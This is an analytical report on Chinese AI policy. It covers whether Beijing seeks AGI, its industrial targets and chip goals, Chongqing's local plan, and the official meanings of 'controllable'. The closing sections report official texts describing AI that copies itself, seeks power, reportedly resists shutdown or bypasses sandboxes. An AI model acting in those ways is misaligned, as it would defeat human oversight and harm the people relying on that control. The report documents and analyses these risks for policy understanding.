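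### The case that AGI is central

In October 2025, five months before the plan, Jamestown argued that AGI is a top priority of the Party's technology planning and that success would close the gap with American companies and tie the most capable systems to Party rule.

Jamestown's argument rests partly on its claim that the official phrase "new-generation AI" has included general AI since 2017, so that later speeches about new-generation AI are also about AGI. It therefore finds AGI ambitions in the 2018 study session, where Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI research, though it accepts that the term AGI was absent. But Jamestown thus treats both the presence and the absence of the term as confirmation, so no text could count against the argument.

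Jamestown's reading of Xi's remarks in April 2025 has a similar weakness. Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative and win the advantage in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the world with its R1 model a few months before, and Jamestown infers that the leadership now saw AGI as within reach. But Xi was talking about AI as a whole. A leader impressed by R1 could just as well have concluded that Chinese models were now good and cheap enough to spread through the economy, and the State Council ordered this spread in August.

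Statements by company heads are weak evidence of the state's goals. Eddie Wu of Alibaba called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and Jamestown quotes him as a sign of what the "Party-state" believes. But Wu runs a private company that sells cloud computing, so he has an interest in persuading customers that demand will keep growing. Officials did not stop him from saying this, which shows that the view is permitted, but they have not repeated it.

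Jamestown's most persuasive argument is that Beijing need not choose between spreading AI through the economy and advancing the frontier. It argues that widespread use brings in revenue and public approval that support research, while research gives China technology that foreigners cannot cut off. The emphasis on applications does not prove a lack of interest in AGI, though many foreign analysts treat it as if it did. The Five-Year Plan has a chapter on advancing models and algorithms next to one on applying AI everywhere. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing gives priority to broad use rather than focusing exclusively on the frontier.

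But this argument shows only that AGI could be a goal, because China would want better chips, stronger basic theory and more capable models even if its leaders thought human-level AI was impossible.

Jamestown also predicted more prescriptive targets in the short run for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The March 2026 plan partly supports this view of where policy was heading, because it names general AI. On capability, however, it provides only for an evaluation system and does not specify what level models should reach.

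### The case that it is not

Chan, writing a month before the plan appeared, and ChinaTalk, in its early 2025 debate, reach the opposite conclusion. Chan argued that few official texts referred to AGI, and that those few seemed to mean general-purpose AI. The Five-Year Plan weakens this argument a little because it mentions AGI more prominently, in wording that is harder to explain as a reference to existing products. Chan also calls the Politburo's 2023 meeting a study session on AI, but it was an ordinary meeting at which the leaders mentioned general AI among other business.

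Chan gives three reasons why Chinese policymakers might care less about AGI than Americans do. One is doubt about the technology. Many American company heads believe that adding computing power to today's type of model will lead to AGI, and they give short timelines. Chinese company heads rarely do, and official documents set dates for adopting AI but none for reaching a given level of capability. Chan cites a senior DeepSeek researcher who warned that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years, but he calls such warnings rare. This is reasonable evidence that officials do not expect AGI soon, but a government can doubt the timing and still want the technology. Planners who think general AI is worth having but don't know which approach will work could be expected to issue an instruction to "explore paths".

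Chan's next reason is that Chinese discussion lacks the American idea that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. He quotes Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at Tencent, who said that Chinese teams can quickly copy and improve on a technical path once someone has shown that it works, as they did with electric vehicles. Yao and the other speaker Chan quotes spoke at an industry event, and neither represents the government. Believers in an "intelligence explosion" would also dispute this confidence in catching up, because if the leading country's AI could speed up its own improvement, the gap would widen while the followers were still copying.

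Chan's last reason is that officials see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and not as a break in human history. The resemblance between AI Plus and "Internet Plus", a 2015 campaign, supports his view. Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS disagrees. She writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that for Beijing, AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology". Official language partly supports her. The State Council wrote in the AI Plus Opinions that AI would bring a revolutionary leap in the "productive forces" and deep changes in the "relations of production". These are Marx's terms for an economy's technology and for the ways in which people own and organise it, and in Marxist theory changes in them drive history. Chan is right that officials do not describe a sudden takeoff. But even if some of this language is ceremonial,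 it suggests that the party expects AI to change society more than the internet did.

In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic says that an earlier national AI "megaproject" received only about 300 million dollars, which went to dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, or about 140 billion dollars, of support for AI over five years. The Believer takes this as proof of commitment. The Skeptic replies that the money is also for robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. The Skeptic adds that it comes to 28 billion dollars a year, while the backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend 100 billion.

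These comparisons show that China was not spending like a country racing to build AGI, but they don't show whether it lacked the will or the means. China added an estimated 1 million or more AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered among small and often underused data centres. The Skeptic argues that someone would have gathered them together if anyone in power had thought AGI was close. That is a good argument about early 2025, although local governments often resist giving up equipment they have paid for, whatever the central government believes.

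The Skeptic's point about regulation is weaker. Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 and then waited months for a licence to open it to the public, which the Skeptic takes as proof that Beijing puts control ahead of speed. But the licence was a condition for offering the chatbot to the public, and Baidu could keep training models while it waited.

The investment argument has also weakened. ChinaTalk wrote that no major start-up was worth more than 3.3 billion dollars, leaving aside DeepSeek, which has no outside investors, and that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. By March 2026, as Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum, the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax and several AI chip makers had gone public. Major banks were also raising their lending to technology companies, some by around 30%. More money for AI companies removes one reason to think that a state push for AGI would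 lack funds, though it does not show that such a push exists.

ChinaTalk found the Skeptic more convincing, and it was right on the question it had asked, which was whether Chinese leaders believed that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant areas was likely within years and were gathering resources accordingly. Chan asks whether there is an "all-out" rush led by the state, and Jamestown asks whether AGI is part of the Party's long-term plans. A government could have AGI as a distant aim without racing towards it, so separating these questions removes much of the disagreement. The sources still disagree about how important the distant aim is, and Jamestown's phrase "top-priority project" goes well beyond a clause that calls for exploration.

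### Chan's three indicators

Because statements can mislead, Chan lists three actions that would show Beijing beginning to race. None had happened when he wrote in February 2026.

He first argues that a government in a hurry would have let companies buy as many of Nvidia's H200 AI chips as possible. Beijing was instead allowing some in while protecting its own chip industry. The Five-Year Plan kept this approach a month later, promising decisive breakthroughs in domestic chips and a "self-reliant and controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that subsidies also favour domestic chips. They have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese processors, and Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips to win public contracts.

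Chip imports are a poor measure of intent, because a government that expected a long race might also refuse foreign chips. New American export rules could cut off Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia, so it could make sense to accept slower progress now for a secure supply later. Low imports may also have nothing to do with Beijing's wishes, because American officials decide what Nvidia may sell. Import figures would not include the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad, or the offshore computing facilities that the planners want to "explore" building.

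Chan's next indicator is whether the state takes control of computing power. China is building a national computing network, but Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, whom Chan cites, presents it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres. Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres. The Five-Year Plan moves a little towards central control. It includes national monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and planners will assess the case for "ultra-large" AI computing clusters before any decision to build them. The outline also says that the market should play a part in building and running computing facilities.

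Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, also writing in the DigiChina forum, gives a less dramatic reason for the scheduling. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce, and many Chinese companies and government bodies still run their own small data centres. By her figures, about 28% of computing in China uses the cloud, compared with around 60% in the United States. Pooling computing power would reduce waste whether or not anyone wanted AGI. A network that sends small jobs to idle data centres is also of limited use for training one very large model, which needs many chips close together.

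The ultra-large clusters would be better suited to that, so a decision to build them would be worth watching. But this indicator mostly detects a race run as a government project, like the wartime Manhattan Project. The United States, which Chan presents as the country obsessed with AGI, has not taken over its companies' data centres. China could race the same way, through private companies with state encouragement, and the indicator would not detect it.

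The remaining indicator is open release, in which developers publish a model for anyone to download and run. Chan expected a racing government to keep its best models secret, but Beijing was promoting open release to spread Chinese AI at home and abroad. The official texts of March 2026 continued that policy. The draft plan's AI Plus box includes an open-source ecosystem for the whole world, and the government work report promised support for open-source communities. But Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute writes in the DigiChina forum that the plan does not prevent companies such as Alibaba from keeping more of their models closed.

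Press reports in mid-2026 said that Beijing was weighing limits on the export of advanced models. This is the nearest any of the three indicators has come to changing. If the government imposed such limits, it would be treating the best Chinese models as strategic assets, the kind of shift that Chan said should get observers' attention. But reports about what officials are considering are much weaker evidence than a published rule.

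Even a published export rule would not by itself show that Beijing believed AGI was near. Beijing might restrict exports to keep commercial technology at home, to gain something to bargain with against American chip controls, or to prevent misuse of the models abroad. Open release would not show the opposite either, because companies often have commercial reasons for it. Sun describes DeepSeek's decision to publish R1 as a bet that made sense when computing power was scarce, since giving the model away let the company compete on efficiency. A developer can also publish one model while keeping a better one for itself, and outsiders could not distinguish this from publishing its best model.

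## The technology goals that national plans set out in detail

Chinese planners are vague about general AI, but they attach dates, numbers or firm orders to several other goals. They want Chinese developers to work with domestic chips and domestic basic software, meaning operating systems, databases and the tools that let programs run on a given chip. They want factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI widely, and scientists to use it to speed up research. To support this, they want more training data and more computing power.

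Officials see these goals as one cycle. Chips and data let companies build models, and customers who use the models pay for the next round of research. In the AI Plus Opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council wrote that new research should support applications and that demand for applications should lead to technical breakthroughs. Officials have set numerical targets for the parts of the cycle that are easy to count, such as sales and adoption. For chips, where American export controls hurt most, they order breakthroughs without setting a public numerical target.

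### The three steps of 2017

The oldest numerical targets still in use come from the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan sets three steps, each with one target for the "core" AI industry and another for related industries that AI would stimulate.

| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
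| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Leads the world overall; the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

On official figures, the core AI industry has already passed its 2030 target. In December 2025 the industry ministry's research institute, CAICT, forecast that the year's total would exceed 1.2 trillion yuan, or about 170 billion dollars, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). A vice minister, Zhang Yunming, gave the same expected figure in January, according to China Daily (2026). By March the minister, Li Lecheng, was presenting it as the actual total, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target set in 2017 for 2025.

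The 1.2 trillion yuan figure is less certain than its repetition suggests. Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reported a lower figure, more than 1 trillion, from a national industry conference in late December 2025. The two figures are compatible because both are minimums, but the gap between them is half of the 2025 target. In October, Wei Wei, head of the ministry's science and technology department, still described the 1.2 trillion as an estimate, as Chen Lin reported in *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元* (2026).

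In December 2026 Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) repeated the figure, announcing that the industry "has surpassed" that mark. This is probably not a total for 2026, though it reads like one. A week earlier Wei's deputy, Yao Jia, had said that the industry probably exceeded 750 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 alone, according to China.com.cn's *工信部：今年上半年我国AI核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026). At that pace the full year would come to more than 1.5 trillion yuan.

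Different bodies also seem to count different things. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) put the capital's core AI industries at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and called this half of the national total, which implies about 700 billion nationwide. If both figures were right, the industry would have grown by some 70% in one year. A change in what officials count is at least as likely as a boom of that size. The reports of Wei's and Yao's remarks contain no definition of "core industry". It is unclear whether the term covers phones and computers with AI functions, and the total would jump if statisticians began to include the full price of each device.

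The category has also changed, from the "AI core industry" in the State Council's 2017 wording to the "core industries of the intelligent economy" in 2025, which could cover more. The 1.2 trillion figure is therefore good evidence that Chinese companies sell far more AI than the planners of 2017 expected, though it is a poor measure of how much more. It is not evidence for the other half of the 2030 goal, becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation, since a country can have a very large AI industry without being that centre. Wei and Yao gave no figure for related industries in these reports, so the 10 trillion target is hard to check.

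### Xi's instructions of April 2025

The Politburo's second study session on AI, on 25 April 2025, included no figures, but it is the best guide to how the leadership ranks these goals. In Xinhua's headline, as translated by CSET, Xi tells officials to persist in self-reliance and to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

On self-reliance, Xi told the Politburo that China must face the gaps in its technology, concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and build a system of hardware and software that it controls itself. He wanted to do this through what the Party calls the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). The old system was the state-run mobilisation behind China's first nuclear weapons and satellites. In the new one, as the independent researcher Kristy Loke explains in DigiChina's forum, the government organises and pays for a good deal but accepts that the market is better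 at delivering breakthroughs.

Xi listed China's advantages in applying AI: plentiful data, a complete range of industries, many places to try AI out, and a large market. He wanted companies to lead innovation together with universities, research institutes and users, and AI to renew old industries and open up new ones. He told officials to use policies including tax, government procurement, intellectual property rules and access to public facilities. He also instructed that AI be used to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research.

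Loke concludes that Beijing thinks it can win the competition with the United States through adoption, without a race to AGI. The headline and much of the text support her. But when Xi listed what China needs to gain superiority in AI, he began with breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and turned to industry only later. Paul Triolo reads the passage on chips as a direct response to American controls and to a likely fear of falling behind. Both readings fit the text, since a leader can want wide use of AI now and still worry about who will supply the chips.

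The choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, suggests less emphasis on the newest technology. Helen Toner describes him as an "old-school machine learning researcher" who works on computer vision and pattern recognition, which are used to identify objects in images. She notes that the readout does not mention language models, AGI, generative AI, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) or agents (which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own).

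The readout of the April session did not mention agents, but that omission was a poor guide to policy. Four months later, the State Council set a numerical target for their spread, one of the few in its AI policy. Officials had therefore either been working on the subject in April or took it up very soon afterwards.

### The AI Plus Opinions

The State Council finished the Opinions on 21 August 2025 and published them on 26 August. They are addressed to every province and ministry and cover six fields.

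| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for science, shared research data, AI in biomanufacturing, quantum and 6G research |
| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and services; crop breeding and farm machinery; companies built around AI |
| Consumption | AI phones, computers, cars, robots and home devices; digital assistants |
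| People's livelihoods | Teaching aids, help with medical diagnosis, care of the elderly, agents for dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs |
| Governance | City services, disaster warning, public security, environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a central role for the United Nations |

Science is first on the list. The State Council wants AI to shorten the path "from zero to one", meaning to a first discovery, and wants research platforms rebuilt around AI. It also wants scholars in philosophy and the social sciences to work with machines. It sets no targets for any of this, and it is hard to see what a useful one would be, since counting AI-assisted papers would reward quantity.

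Eight supporting tasks follow the six fields. They cover models, data, computing power, conditions for applications, open source, talent, policy and security. The State Council wants publicly funded projects to release their copyrighted content lawfully for AI use, and encourages experiments in paying data suppliers according to the value their data adds. It encourages universities to give students course credit for contributions to open-source software. It wants breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and supports developing models along several technical paths at once, including new basic architectures. It favours funding from "patient capital", meaning investors who can wait years for a return.

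The Opinions call for China to integrate AI broadly and deeply with the six fields by 2027, and for adoption of "new generation" smart devices and agents to exceed 70%. By 2030 adoption is to exceed 90%, and the intelligent economy is to be a major source of growth. By 2035 China is to have fully entered a stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The two adoption rates are the only numerical targets.

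The 2027 and 2030 targets are adoption rates for devices and agents, but people often misreport them as shares of the economy, as though AI were to run 90% of Chinese business by 2030. CSET's English translation may add to the confusion by using "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, where the Chinese uses 应用普及率, roughly "rate of widespread use", for both.

The misreport is far off when compared with the size of the economy. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, put the country's 2025 output at 140.19 trillion yuan in its annual report to the legislature, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026). The core AI industry's 1.2 trillion would be less than 1% of that, even if all of it counted as value added. The commission put the core industries of the digital economy, a much larger category, at a little over 10.5% of output.

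The State Council did not say what the 70% and 90% are percentages of. They could refer to people, households, companies or devices sold, and how close China is to the targets depends heavily on which. The commission counted more than 600 million users of large models at the end of 2025, or somewhat over 40% of the population. The ministry puts AI use among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. If the measure is new phones and computers, manufacturers could reach 90% by putting an AI assistant on nearly every device they sell, whether or not anyone uses it.

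The ministry has begun to settle part of this. By October 2026, according to Chen, it had issued national standards that grade the intelligence of seven kinds of device, including phones, computers, televisions and glasses. More than 100 products had reached the "assistance" grade, meaning they can understand what a user intends and offer help unprompted. Statisticians could use these grades to decide which devices count as "new generation". Agents are harder to count, since one person may use several and a company may run thousands.

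### How the 90% target reached Chongqing

Chongqing is a large municipality in the south-west that ranks as a province, so the Opinions were addressed directly to its government. Eleven months later, on 31 July 2026, the city issued its own AI development plan for 2026 to 2030 and sent it to its districts and counties. The plan repeats almost word for word the national target that adoption of new-generation AI devices, agents and the like should exceed 90% by 2030.

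The city's plan changes the State Council's wording slightly, from "smart devices" (智能终端) to "AI devices" (人工智能终端). The new term is narrower on paper, because an ordinary smartphone is a smart device but may lack AI functions. The plan also leaves out the 70% target for 2027, so the city has no public milestone before the final year.

The plan's table of 13 indicators, from which the rows below come, shows how much the target binds anyone.

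| Indicator | 2025 | 2030 target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of new-generation AI devices, agents and the like | No figure | 90% | Expected |
| Core industries of the intelligent economy | No figure | 250 billion yuan | Expected |
| AI computing power the city can schedule | 30,000 PFLOPS | 150,000 PFLOPS | Expected |
| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 | Expected |
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 | Expected |
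| Illegal information in training data | No figure | At most 5% | Binding |
| Model output that passes content checks | No figure | At least 90% | Binding |

Chinese planners mark a target as "expected" (预期性) when they hope markets and policy will bring it about, and as "binding" (约束性) when the government is responsible for meeting it. Of Chongqing's 13 indicators, only the two on content are binding. The 90% adoption rate is an expected target, and a note under the table describes the targets as guidance on direction and a reference for policy.

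The plan also gives no starting value for the adoption rate, so readers cannot tell whether 90% would mean doubling present use or adding a few percentage points. Chongqing promises to set up a statistical system for the intelligent economy and to monitor key AI indicators, "in line with national arrangements". It therefore adopted the target before it had a way to measure it, and is waiting for the central government to supply one. The core industries of the intelligent economy also have a 2030 target but no figure for 2025.

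The city can promote things that would raise adoption. It wants local companies to make AI phones, computers, glasses and watches. It plans 50 "AI+" factories, 50 schools and 30 hospitals, and a platform for testing and certifying agents. A new body is to coordinate departments, and officials will review the plan halfway through. The plan also repeats the national clause on exploring paths for general AI and gives the city's general AI institute a leading role in research.

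Local governments probably treat most national AI targets this way. They repeat the number but leave open how it is defined, what the baseline is and who is responsible if it is missed. The list of projects, which city officials chose to suit local industries such as cars, is more practical. Other cities may go further, but a provincial plan that includes the 90% target is weak evidence that anyone there has worked out how to reach it.

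### Chips, computing and data in the plans for 2026

The government work report was one of two documents in March 2026 that carried the AI Plus programme into the new planning period. According to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), Premier Li Qiang's report was the first to propose new forms of the "intelligent economy". It called for faster adoption of new-generation devices and agents, and for large-scale commercial use of AI in key industries. These goals use the language of the Opinions and are now among the government's tasks for the year.

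The 15th Five-Year Plan includes both parts of Xi's April 2025 instructions. It covers self-reliance with an order to take "extraordinary measures" on chips and basic software, and application with a chapter on using AI throughout industry and society. Most of its AI tasks have no numerical target of their own.

Progress on chips is hard to judge from official texts. The planning commission reported that China had made new breakthroughs in developing its own chips, and that integrated circuit output rose by 10.9% in 2025 and export value by 27.4%. Those figures include the cheap chips that go into cars and washing machines, so they are weak evidence of progress on the processors that train large models.

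Computing power is easier to count. China Daily quotes Zhang's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the country's AI computing capacity in 2025, where one EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second. Chongqing's 30,000 PFLOPS, or 30 EFLOPS, would be about 2% of that, and the city aims to increase its capacity fivefold by 2030. It intends to get some of the increase through a faster network to data centres in Hami, in the far western region of Xinjiang. This follows a national policy of moving computing to western regions, where land and electricity are cheap. Capacity figures include idle data centres as well as busy ones, so they do not show how much work the machines do.

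Officials count data in "high-quality datasets", which are collections cleaned and labelled for training AI. The industry ministry says it has helped build more than 500 for industrial use. According to Xinhua, Xia Bing, deputy head of the National Data Administration, told a conference in December that his agency was guiding 106 industry consortia and that a network of 39 cities did the labelling. Chongqing alone wants to go from 85 datasets to 5,000 in five years. Such a target gives officials a reason to split one collection into ten, and the city's table does not require anyone to train a model on the results.

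Basic software has a better record, at least by the ministry's account. Liu Yulin, a ministry official, said at a briefing in August 2026 that Huawei's HarmonyOS had become the world's third-largest phone operating system and that users had downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times (*Beijing Daily*, 2026). These are signs of less dependence on foreign suppliers, but a phone operating system does not replace the software that American chip makers provide for training AI.

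### Warnings against duplicated spending

A national target can lead every province to build the same thing, and Xi has publicly complained about this. In March 2024 he told delegates from Jiangsu province to avoid a headlong rush and a bubble in new industries, and not to follow a single model everywhere. In July 2025 he asked a central conference on cities whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. *People's Daily* printed the remark.

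The warning came about a month before the Opinions, which are meant to spread AI everywhere, but the two are compatible. Officials want every province to use AI, but they do not want each one to subsidise its own data centres, chip firms and robot makers, because the result is idle machines and price wars. The State Council therefore told local governments to adapt the programme to local conditions, and promised better evaluation and risk management for state investment in AI.

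The central government has also tried to limit the subsidies. The planning commission's report describes 66 detailed rules for reviewing local policies, including rules on selective subsidies and on attempts to stop companies from moving away. The commission says officials have "effectively curbed" cut-throat competition between localities for investment, but this is the government's assessment of its own work, and local plans give reason to doubt it.

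Chongqing's plan promises support for clusters of companies in five AI industries and names the districts where each should grow. It lists 14 districts for robots and other embodied AI, 12 for smart cars, and 8 each for smart homes and low-altitude aircraft such as drones. Many districts appear on several lists. The drafters may intend a division of labour, with one district making motors and another writing software, but the lists don't specify one. If 14 districts of one municipality each try to attract robot companies, Xi's question applies within Chongqing as much as between provinces.

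Local officials have understandable reasons for this. A district left off the list may lose money and attention, while one on it risks little if its cluster never appears. Central warnings change these incentives only if wasting money hurts officials more than missing out on a favoured industry. The indicators in Chongqing's plan, such as the number of AI companies and the amount of computing power, reward expansion, and none of them measures waste.

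### The industry ministry's priorities in late 2026

The latest detailed statement of technology priorities comes from Wei Wei's remarks at an AI Plus conference in Beijing in December 2026. *6600家、超1.2万亿元！我国人工智能产业规模迈上新台阶* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, gives the Chinese wording. The ministry will keep pushing to "storm" (攻坚, a military term for taking a fortified position) high-end chips and underlying algorithms. For brain-inspired AI and world models, it uses the much milder phrase "forward-looking arrangements" (前瞻布局).

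A world model learns how its surroundings behave and can predict what will happen next, such as where a cup will land if a robot drops it. Many researchers think robots will need this ability. The 2017 plan already included brain-inspired AI among its breakthroughs for 2030, while world models have become prominent more recently. Some scientists consider both possible routes to more general AI, but Wei did not present them that way in the published reports. He named them as frontier technologies, then discussed raw materials, equipment manufacturing and using the 60 billion yuan (about 9 billion dollar) national AI fund to attract private investment.

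Most of the ministry's announcements that autumn were about factories and shops. It had drawn up more than 1,000 promising uses of AI in 20 industries and brought over 5,000 companies together with suppliers. It planned to include AI computers and phones in the state's trade-in subsidies for consumers. On 20 October an official said the ministry was drafting new measures on intelligent manufacturing, according to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet (2026). Under these measures, industrial agents would be deployed cautiously, each only after testing showed it was ready.

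Despite this activity, the published figures do not show that AI use among major manufacturers has risen since the end of 2025. In December Xinhua reported that the share using AI "has exceeded 30 percent" since the campaign for AI in manufacturing began in late 2025. But in March it had already quoted the minister as saying that the share was over 30% at the end of 2025. Both figures are minimums, so adoption may have risen in between.

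The hardest tasks have also changed little. The 2017 plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Nine years later, although the industry was already larger than planned for 2030, high-end chips and underlying algorithms were still the first two items on Wei's list.

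## What officials mean by keeping AI under control

When Chinese planners ask for "self-reliant and controllable" hardware, they mean hardware whose supply no foreign government can cut off. The same word, 可控 (*kekong*, "controllable"), also appears in safety standards and in speeches about machines that might stop obeying people. Readers of the English translation can easily mistake a sentence about supply chains for one about rogue AI.

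Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum on Xi's July 2026 speech, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls controllability a constant theme of Chinese AI policy and warns that the term's meaning varies widely. Her examples are political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Officials also use the word to mean human control over what a system does, the sense closest to foreign debates about AGI.

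### Four senses of "controllable"

Three of the four examples below come from *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote the framework with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

| Sense | Official wording | Issuer |
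|---|---|---|
| Domestic supply | A "self-reliant and controllable" (自主可控) ecosystem of hardware and software | 15th Five-Year Plan |
| Political control of content | False or biased training data affects a model's "value alignment" and may even lead it to output illegal information | TC260 |
| Security and reliability | Sandboxes and other arrangements that keep "risks controllable" (风险可控) | TC260 |
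| Human command | Models that act on their own challenge AI's "operational controllability" and "interruptibility" (操作可控性、可中断性) | TC260 |

TC260's framework lists supply cut-offs among the safety risks inherent in AI, next to faulty chips and insecure software. TC260 writes that "certain countries" use technology monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain, which creates a serious risk of losing chips, software, tools and services. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews calls this the most notable clause in the framework because it treats American export controls as an AI risk.

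The sentence on content shows what political control means in practice, though it does not contain the word 可控. TC260 uses "alignment" here to mean something closer to editorial control, since the danger it describes is bad data spoiling a model's values and therefore its output. In China, illegal output includes material that officials consider a threat to the state's ideology, and OhmyNews also finds this threat among the risks the framework lists. The binding targets in Chongqing's plan show that local officials treat this kind of control as the least negotiable.

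In the phrase about sandboxes, "controllable" describes the risk rather than the AI itself. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which companies can test a product and officials tolerate some mistakes. The risk is controllable if any failure stays small, even if the product is badly designed or nobody fully understands it.

"Interruptibility" means that a person can stop a system during a task. TC260 uses the term in a box about AI models that have reportedly resisted being shut down, so it must refer to human control of the system.

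Leaders' statements are often harder to classify. In his World AI Conference speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, Xi (2026) said that China was improving its laws, policies, application norms and ethical principles to make sure that AI is "safe, secure and controllable". These are all tools for governing companies and users, which suggests that he meant the state's control of an industry. But he went on to compare AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Since a horse has a rider, he could also have meant people's command of the technology.

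### How "loss of control" entered official texts

The opposite term, 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control"), has an equally broad range of meanings. In its passage on robots, TC260 uses it for a single machine that goes wrong in a warehouse or on a production line and sets off a chain of accidents. At the other extreme, it refers to AI escaping human authority altogether.

The extreme case has been in the framework since TC260, a body of cybersecurity experts, released the first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), on 9 September 2024. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which cites Reuters, the drafters wrote that nobody could rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. They did not claim that this was likely.

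According to Outlook India, TC260's 2025 revision added to the scenario the possibility that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it began to gather resources and seek power. The revision also introduced a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival and development.

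*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the revised framework as an account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks. The evidence for 2025 supports little more than that. The CAC supervised the work and could have removed the passage, so the regulator at least accepted it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests the CAC also has an institutional motive, arguing that it uses TC260's annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

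Arcesati writes that Xi also warned of loss of control, at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but he was discussing future technologies in general. The Five-Year Plan's list of future industries includes fusion and brain-computer interfaces, so he may not have been referring to AI. In May, the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

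In July, a few days before the World AI Conference, Xi spoke at a national science and technology conference. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing in the DigiChina forum, says that he gave AI safety more substantial attention there than leaders usually do, but she does not quote the remarks. Arcesati calls the World AI Conference speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, so the earlier remarks probably did not include the term, at least as published.

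After the speech, officials used the idea freely. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass their sandboxes (sealed computing environments for testing software) and attack real systems outside. Two weeks later the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said governments should strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" (PTI, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity*, 2026). He was responding to questions about American researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone. He neither endorsed nor dismissed that fear, and repeated Xi's call for global governance.

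### The risk passages of Xi's speech

Xi made safety the second of his four observations, after openness and innovation. He asked his audience to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, to prevent abuse and malicious use, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he raised the subject again, saying they must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

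The terms "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) match categories in the governance framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework's first edition concentrated on inherent risks and risks from AI's applications, while the second paid more attention to secondary risks, such as effects on employment and ethics.

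In the third edition, TC260 defines inherent risks as weaknesses in the models, algorithms, data and computing facilities themselves, a category that includes both chatbots that invent facts and American export controls. Application risks come from misuse, abuse and malicious use. Secondary risks are the effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, which include lost jobs and may even include AI "breaking away from human control". Because these categories are so broad, Xi's phrase is weak evidence of which risks worry him. His separate sentences on human control and loss of control are much better evidence.

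Xi's July 2026 call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response repeated a list from the readout of the April 2025 study session. The purpose in 2025 was to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". In 2026 it was to keep AI always under human control, which leaves much less room for the other senses of the word.

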